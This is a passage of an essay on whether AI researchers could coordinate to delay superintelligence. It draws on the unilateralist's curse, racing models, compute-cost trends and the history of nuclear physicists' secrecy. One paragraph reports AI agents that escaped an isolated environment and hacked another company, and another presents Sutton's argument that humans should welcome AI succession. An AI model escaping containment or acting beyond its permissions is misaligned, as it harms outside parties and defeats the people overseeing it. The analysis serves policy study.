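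He gave a different objection when campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023. He told the news agency AFP that the language models of the time couldn't become human-level general intelligence because they couldn't do the many-step reasoning that science requires. In response to concerns about misinformation, he asked why nobody had banned the internet. His claim about the limits of language models looks much weaker now that they produce original mathematics, but his 2010 argument doesn't depend on it. He opposes halting the research from which he expects safety to come, but he doesn't reject delay on principle, since he proposed the AI Nanny a year after the 2010 essay.

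Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not to resist it. He later gave the argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no unified view of how the world should run, and nobody to enforce one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
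4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI. His first step has the same role as competition in Vinge's argument, and the same gap, because rivals who disagree about almost everything can still agree not to do one thing. Even if succession were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that people should welcome it. Sutton's case for welcoming it relies on a further judgement, that humanity can regard AIs as its offspring and take pride in them. A researcher who shares that judgement won't see the replacement of humans as a loss to be prevented.

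The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody should build AGI, yet the AGI Society lists him among its conference's committee members. He argues that people probably can't control a superintelligence and that no one has shown otherwise. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he compared AGI research to human cloning and proposed review boards like those that vet medical experiments. Experts would decide whether each research proposal concerned a system for a limited task or might lead to full AGI. Research that might lead to full AGI could lose its funding or be banned, with an exception for work on safety and control.

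His proposal comes closest of these to something a scientific society could run. But the experts would have to recognise dangerous work in advance. A board in 2013 might well have classed a program that predicts the next word of a text as an ordinary system with a limited task, yet today's general-purpose models grew out of such programs. A board that classed anything similar as dangerous would have blocked much harmless research.

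Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, take a narrower position than Yampolskiy. Both signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In 2025 both supported a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Such a ban would allow AGI, and would allow superintelligence once those conditions were met. Hinton hadn't signed the call for a six-month pause, because he thought China would continue if America stopped. Researchers' stated positions therefore depend partly on what they expect rivals to do.

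### Benefits delayed and losses that can't be undone

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an intelligence explosion could bring the benefits of AI much sooner, but it could also leave humanity without control of superhuman systems.

The argument from delayed benefits is that people die while they wait for a superintelligence that could save them. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, an unsafe one would kill everybody, and the chance of an unsafe one is 10%, the median in the 2024 survey. If developers built it now, 90% of living people would survive on average. Waiting a year would save more of them only if it cut the risk below about 9.3%, and waiting ten years only if it cut the risk below about 2.7%.

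These assumptions favour speed, since a real superintelligence wouldn't abolish death overnight. Even so, a short delay needs to achieve surprisingly little to be justified, while a long one needs to achieve a lot. The case for a long delay therefore depends largely on whether safety research can progress without more advanced systems to study. Goertzel thinks it mostly can't. If he is right, a long delay would lead to more deaths and do little to improve safety.

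The calculation also ignores everyone not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that, on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could contain so many people. But counting future people also means counting what they would lose if humanity never built advanced AI. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports a delay, but it supports permanent prevention only if superintelligence can never be made safe, as Yampolskiy believes.

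*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, recommends conservative limits because no one knows where the danger begins. Developers can start again if they stop too early, but they may never regain control if they lose it. This argument from irreversible loss conflicts with Goertzel's plan to learn by building, which works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice.

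Both sides could cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem. People noticed, stopped the agents and investigated, which is how Goertzel would expect the field to learn. But the agents had already escaped an environment meant to isolate them, and a more capable system might have been harder to stop.

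## How outsiders and rivals undo an agreement

Even if most AGI researchers agreed to hold back, someone who had never joined the agreement could still build the system they were trying to avoid, and so could a member who changed their mind. Some of these people would believe the system was safe. Others might accept that it was dangerous but want to build it before a rival did.

### The most optimistic developer decides

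Sincere disagreement can undo an agreement even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who could each take a step that would affect everyone. Each wants what is best for everyone and acts on their own estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to act for the step to be taken, and the person most likely to act is the one with the highest estimate. If the step is harmful, the more people who could take it, the more likely at least one of them is to overestimate its value badly enough to try. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

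An outsider can reveal a secret even when everyone who holds it has chosen to keep it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

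To put numbers on the curse, let the true value of building a superintelligence be −1, so that nobody should build it. Let each developer's estimate of that value have a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens when its error is greater than 1. The probability of this, p, is about 16%. If there are N developers and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

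1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This comes to 16% for one developer, 58% for five and 97% for twenty, even though the developers' estimates are right on average.

Real developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so their errors aren't independent. If all five always made the same error, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 16%, the same as for a single developer. Partly shared errors would put it between 16% and the 58% for independent errors. But people who think AGI is a bad idea are less likely to become AGI developers, which raises the chance. If the five developers overestimated the value by half a unit on average, with independent errors around that average, it would be 84%.

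An agreement also has to last. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of breaking it each year, the chance that all five keep it for 20 years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance would be 67% with one developer and well under 1% with twenty.

The curse can also stop an agreement from starting. Some treaties take effect only once every signatory has ratified them, so the most pessimistic signatory can block them. If an agreement had a true value of +1 and five parties could each veto it, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one would veto it by mistake. A society that wanted every capable developer to sign would have to either wait for the most reluctant, in which case the agreement might never begin, or start without them and leave them free to build.

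### How a group can protect itself

Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest way is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. An AGI society could help, since it already organises meetings. But people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and sharing the details of a dangerous method might itself cause the harm.

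Developers can also correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each developer's choice changes the outcome only if all the others have decided against building, which would suggest that its own estimate is too high. It should therefore require a higher estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a single developer to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If four developers used that threshold in the example above, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that agents who understand the curse can adjust for it, so it isn't a flaw in collective action as such. That is true in theory, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning in practice. A company that thinks it knows more than its rivals will also see little reason to discount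 its own opinion.

Voting is easier. If five developers agreed to follow the majority, a mistaken launch would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of one would fall from 58% to 3%. Even with the upward bias of half a unit, the chance would fall from 84% to 17%.

For an AGI society, the harder question is who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out anyone who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote of the AGI Society's members would probably favour building for the same reason. A party might also want to vote but intend to build whatever the result. Excluding it may be fair but would not remove its ability to build.

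Governments can compel the losing side to comply, but only within their own borders. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws recreates the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the most optimistic nation will permit what the others forbid. That may still be an improvement, because if national laws replaced twenty independent developers with three governments, each as likely to err as a single developer, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 97% to 40%. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, also thinks a race between governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might be impossible to coordinate.

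In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often limit the curse already. Most cities could probably afford to start cooling the planet by releasing sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have long experience of negotiating about such things. Likewise, a researcher can advance a promising drug that might have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has no such safeguards, as tends to happen with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought future AI fitted all three descriptions.

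People who act alone have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, since dissidents brought about many advances that their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. In the case of superintelligence, a good historical record is also weak evidence that mavericks rarely make mistakes that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record one.

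### Cheaper training creates more developers

The number of developers who could act alone can grow over time. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 729 in six years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1.4 million, even if chips got no cheaper. An agreement that initially had to cover a handful of companies would by then have to cover many companies, universities and rich individuals.

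The true rate is very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a standard estimate of about 3× per year, based on a study by Ho and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which counts improvements made after the initial training, found a factor of 16 to 60. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets roughly 3.5 from the length of tasks models can complete, but its estimate of how much extra compute helps comes from only two families of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from about 1.1 to 300. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

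| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Cost of a $1 billion run after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $16 million |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | $1.4 million |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | $540,000 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | $1,000 |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's range | 2 cents |

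It is unrealistic to expect that training one of today's best models will cost two cents in six years. The highest estimated rates of reduction probably can't last that long, and they may partly reflect weak measurement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but called the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI adds that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them equally at real work.

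An agreement that limited the largest training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so small developers benefit less from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that developers historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest advances. If so, outsiders would catch up more slowly under a cap than the table suggests. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments that used at most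 10¹⁸ operations to models trained with 10²³.

A cap would do less to limit another source of progress, better data. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, while using about 3% of the compute. Outsiders can therefore save money by learning from models that the leaders have released. Someone who obtained a copy of a dangerous model wouldn't need to train one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

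*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of this progress. The "access effect" is that more developers can reach any given capability. The "performance effect" is that every developer gets more from the same budget, so the biggest spenders reach a dangerous capability first and have moved well beyond it by the time others reach it. That head start could give the leaders time to discover dangers and build defences. But an agreement that stopped the leaders' progress would let outsiders close the gap, giving the leaders more and more reason to abandon the agreement.

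Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can't make researchers forget a method the way it can confiscate chips. An agreement that doesn't slow this progress, by limiting research or otherwise, will therefore probably weaken over time.

### When rivals would both hold back

Developers who agree about the danger may still race, for the competitive reasons Vinge gave. Whether they do depends partly on how large they think the danger is. A simple game with illustrative payoffs can show how.

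Two developers each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If either races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to each of them. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. A lone racer therefore gets 10(1 − r) − 100r on average, which simplifies to 10 − 110r. The same method gives the other average payoffs:

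| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4 | −100r |
| **Developer races** | 10 − 110r | 5 − 105r |

If r is below about 1%, both developers do better when both race than when both hold back, so they have nothing to agree on. Inspections wouldn't help because, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

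If r is between about 1% and 5.5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would rather hold back together than race together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 3%, a developer gets 6.7 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 4 by holding back too. An agreement would survive only if the expected penalty for racing were more than this gain of 2.7. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 5.4.

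Above about 5.5%, it becomes an assurance game, in which each developer does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so the developer might as well try to win. Both developers can end up racing or holding back indefinitely, but shared belief in the danger, together with enough trust, can keep them both holding back without penalties.

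Developers need less trust in each other as the danger rises. If r is 6%, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 89% confident that its rival will. If r is 10%, 47% confidence is enough, and if r is 20%, 20% confidence is enough. With more rivals, it is harder to be confident that all of them will hold back. A developer that thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, should expect all four to do so only 66% of the time.

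A society of experts can't impose penalties, so it could do little about the prisoner's dilemma directly. But if it had good evidence that the risk was above 5.5%, it could turn the dilemma into an assurance game by convincing both developers. It would have to do this openly, because each developer also needs to know that the other is convinced. A meeting where rivals respond to the same evidence in front of one another would work better than private advice.

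One unconvinced developer could undo the effect. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 10% and the other at 0.5%. The optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. Knowing this, the pessimist will race too, because its expected payoff is −5.5 if it races and −10 if it holds back. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were at least as divided over the chance of extinction as these developers are over the risk of racing, so each developer could find experts to support what it already wanted to do.

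The experts might also agree on a risk estimate that is too low to stop the race. In this game, the race would continue even if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 3%, which most people would consider appalling.

The thresholds depend on the assumed payoffs and shouldn't be taken as estimates. If a catastrophe were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game at a risk of only about 0.6%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created a 15% risk, a developer would do slightly better by holding back even when its rival raced (−10 instead of −10.75).

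### A race to skimp on safety

Competition adds danger if developers neglect precautions in order to finish sooner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race of this kind on the following assumptions:

- There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
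- The team with the highest value of c − s wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 for teams that don't mind who wins to 1 for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

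Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

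s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous and takes more risks.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
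| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful only when it is far enough ahead, and two teams that know they are nearly level will both take large risks.

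Adding teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

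These results complicate the case for openness, which most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured. Developers in the assurance game need to know whether their rivals are holding back, but those in the race model can take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are. An AGI society might therefore do more good by publicising developers' safety practices than by ranking their systems, though a ranking may help governments anticipate the danger. The model doesn't show which effect is larger, because its teams can't choose to stop and no government can regulate them. In the model, they also treat a disaster as no worse than total defeat by a hated rival, whereas a team that expected a disaster to kill its own members might be more careful.

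Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them. They think teams that coordinated could also agree to abandon the equilibrium. A scientific society could help build trust, but companies and governments would decide on mergers.

### AI compared with nuclear weapons

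Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, notes that some proponents of a singularity cite the failures of nuclear non-proliferation as a reason to expect that regulation of AI would fail too. In the outline of a later paper, Shulman and Armstrong compare nuclear weapons with AI and conclude that states would have more to gain from controlling AI but would find it harder to coordinate.

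They would have more to gain partly because a small lead in AI might be decisive. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and none of them gained permanent control over the others. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might amount to many generations of technology, perhaps enough to disarm a rival's nuclear forces safely. Other states therefore have a strong reason to want an agreement, but an equally strong reason to race if they don't trust it.

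AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its risk of accidents. Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used, and deterrence has so far discouraged their use. Developing AI could itself cause a catastrophe, and everyone would bear that risk, while whoever finished first would get most of the benefits. Shulman and Armstrong think we can learn little from nuclear history about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid such a risk, because the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated that an accidental global catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

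Agreement would be harder to reach because each advance in AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits long before AI becomes dangerous. Compliance would also be harder to check. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both very intrusively. This now looks somewhat too pessimistic, since Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. But the algorithmic progress described above reduces the number of chips a violator needs, so Shulman and Armstrong would eventually be right again.

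Punishment could also come too late. States can impose sanctions on a country that secretly builds a nuclear weapon, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. In the two-developer game, a penalty deters a violator only if it expects to face the penalty after winning. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations early enough for other states to intervene.

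Shulman and Armstrong suggest that if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else and then proceed slowly. Like Goertzel's Nanny, this would end the competition by letting somebody win, and everyone else would have to trust the winner.

The history of arms control gives limited grounds for optimism. Tomasik quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a military technology it wanted and could develop at the time. Greenwood later considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it restricted one use of an existing technology and didn't stop new development. Tomasik cites bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as more hopeful precedents.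 Greenwood's finding is compatible with restraint on AI if the danger changes what governments want, as it does in the assurance game, but much less so with an agreement that requires a government to give up something it still wants.

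## Physicists and nuclear weapons

Nuclear physicists in 1939 were unusually well placed to hold back a dangerous technology. Only a few laboratories could do the decisive experiments, many of their scientists knew one another, and some foresaw the bomb before any government took much interest. They didn't prevent the weapon, though they delayed the spread of some results and later helped shape treaties.

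### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying in 1933, when he realised that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If one particle striking a nucleus could make it emit two, those two could strike further nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

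The discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, made the danger much more plausible. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

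A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons to cause more fissions. Two groups were trying to find out, one at Columbia and one under Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris. Szilard needed both to keep quiet, and he came close:

- On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to withhold their results, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy.
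- In mid-March, having received no cable, Joliot's group published the finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.
- A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to delay the Columbia papers. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's wish.
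- On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.
- In early April, Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless and that the group there had promised to cooperate. Joliot still chose to publish.

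By then two prominent British physicists had agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr had agreed to go along with it despite his doubts. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which then began to support research.

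This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one laboratory's decision to publish overrode everyone else's restraint. But Joliot had sensible reasons to publish. He thought a bomb was many years away, and he was right about the only kind anyone had yet imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. He expected private manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway. If a rival published first, his group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.

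Joliot's group also doubted that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, particularly when the proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. Weart suggests that the French would have found the proposal more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. A scientific society might have given Szilard the standing he lacked. It could also have told Joliot which of his rivals had agreed to stay silent, though it couldn't have guaranteed that they would.

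### How American physicists learned to withhold papers

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists kept publishing. By then, Szilard had helped to start the American bomb effort. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research and urged an American response. Szilard's fear of Germany led him both to oppose publication and to promote the bomb effort.

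He hoped that the resulting government committee would impose secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, because they would give up their chance to make a name for themselves. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral told the scientists to organise their own censorship.

Szilard first withheld his own paper, which argued that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. The new element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard implied that an official system of secrecy was coming, and Turner asked the journal to delay his paper.

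But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in the same process, apparently without noticing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on the National Research Council, then asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. A committee of physicists would approve the harmless ones for publication and circulate the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates.

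Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Physicists were promised credit for the papers they withheld, which removed one reason to defect. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through a single editor, and France was falling to Germany, which changed minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. An AGI society that tried to copy the plan would have no single editor to rely on.

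### Whether secrecy misled the German programme

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

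In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured neutron absorption in German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. *Piles of piles* (2020) blames the switch on an error by Bothe. On this view, Szilard's intervention might have been very important, and Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

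Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite really was too impure to be practical. The table gives each material's capture cross section (how readily it absorbs neutrons) in millibarns. A German physicist had calculated that a reactor couldn't work if its carbon had a cross section above 7.8 millibarns.

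| Graphite | Wartime figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, which Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGS/AGX, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, made from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Pure carbon comes to about 3.2. Most of the difference in the German graphite came from traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron but concluded that nobody could produce purer carbon in practice. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed whatever coke they could get.

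If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look for boron sooner, but it wouldn't have given them usable graphite. Their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had already predicted nearly the same figure for pure carbon. This casts doubt on the most famous success of scientific self-censorship. The secrecy may have had more effect elsewhere, since Weart notes that British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon.

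### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet programme, later said that the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were building a bomb (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books). While serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he inferred that the work had become a secret military project and wrote to several scientists and officials, including Stalin.

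The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) credits the letter with prompting Stalin to start a bomb programme. That is probably too simple. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The historian David Holloway gives a different account in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In 1941 a Soviet spy in London passed on a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work.

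Secrecy also came too late to hide the basic idea. Two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Holloway says they relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) proposed military work on atomic energy, citing research that had mostly been published abroad.

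When researchers abruptly stop publishing on a subject, their rivals can infer that it is important. A long-established review system that let most papers through would reveal less, though it could not have stopped the spies.

### Attempts to influence how governments used the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. His superiors asked him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and he agreed. The work continued, and Rotblat later wrote that many colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others wanted to end the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

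Organised dissent came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished their main task and had more time to think (Arms Control Wonk, *The Franck Report*, 2011). *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 11 June 1945), which Szilard helped write, argued that America couldn't keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that once other countries knew of it, an arms race was certain unless there was effective international control. It urged the government to treat use of the bomb as a question of long-term policy rather than military convenience. It proposed demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area in front of representatives of the future United Nations (La radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*).

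The government's advisory committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and still saw no alternative to using the bomb. A panel of four physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had rejected public, detailed surrender terms. Truman didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

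The Franck committee's forecast was accurate. The first Soviet test came four years later, in August 1949. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer worked on the Soviet project in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved over 600,000. But a demonstration in the desert would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, so avoiding a race depended on the proposed international control. The American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed.

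### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The physicists had more formal power in 1949. After the Soviet test, the United States Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". A fission bomb would ignite the weapon's fuel, and designers could add almost unlimited fuel, so it might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed such a programme.

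Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. Their reasons were partly moral and partly strategic:

- The weapon's purpose would be to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians.
- The fallout from a few such bombs might have global effects.
- An American programme wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from starting its own.
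- If the Soviet Union did use one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its many fission bombs.
- By holding back, America could set an example of limits on war.

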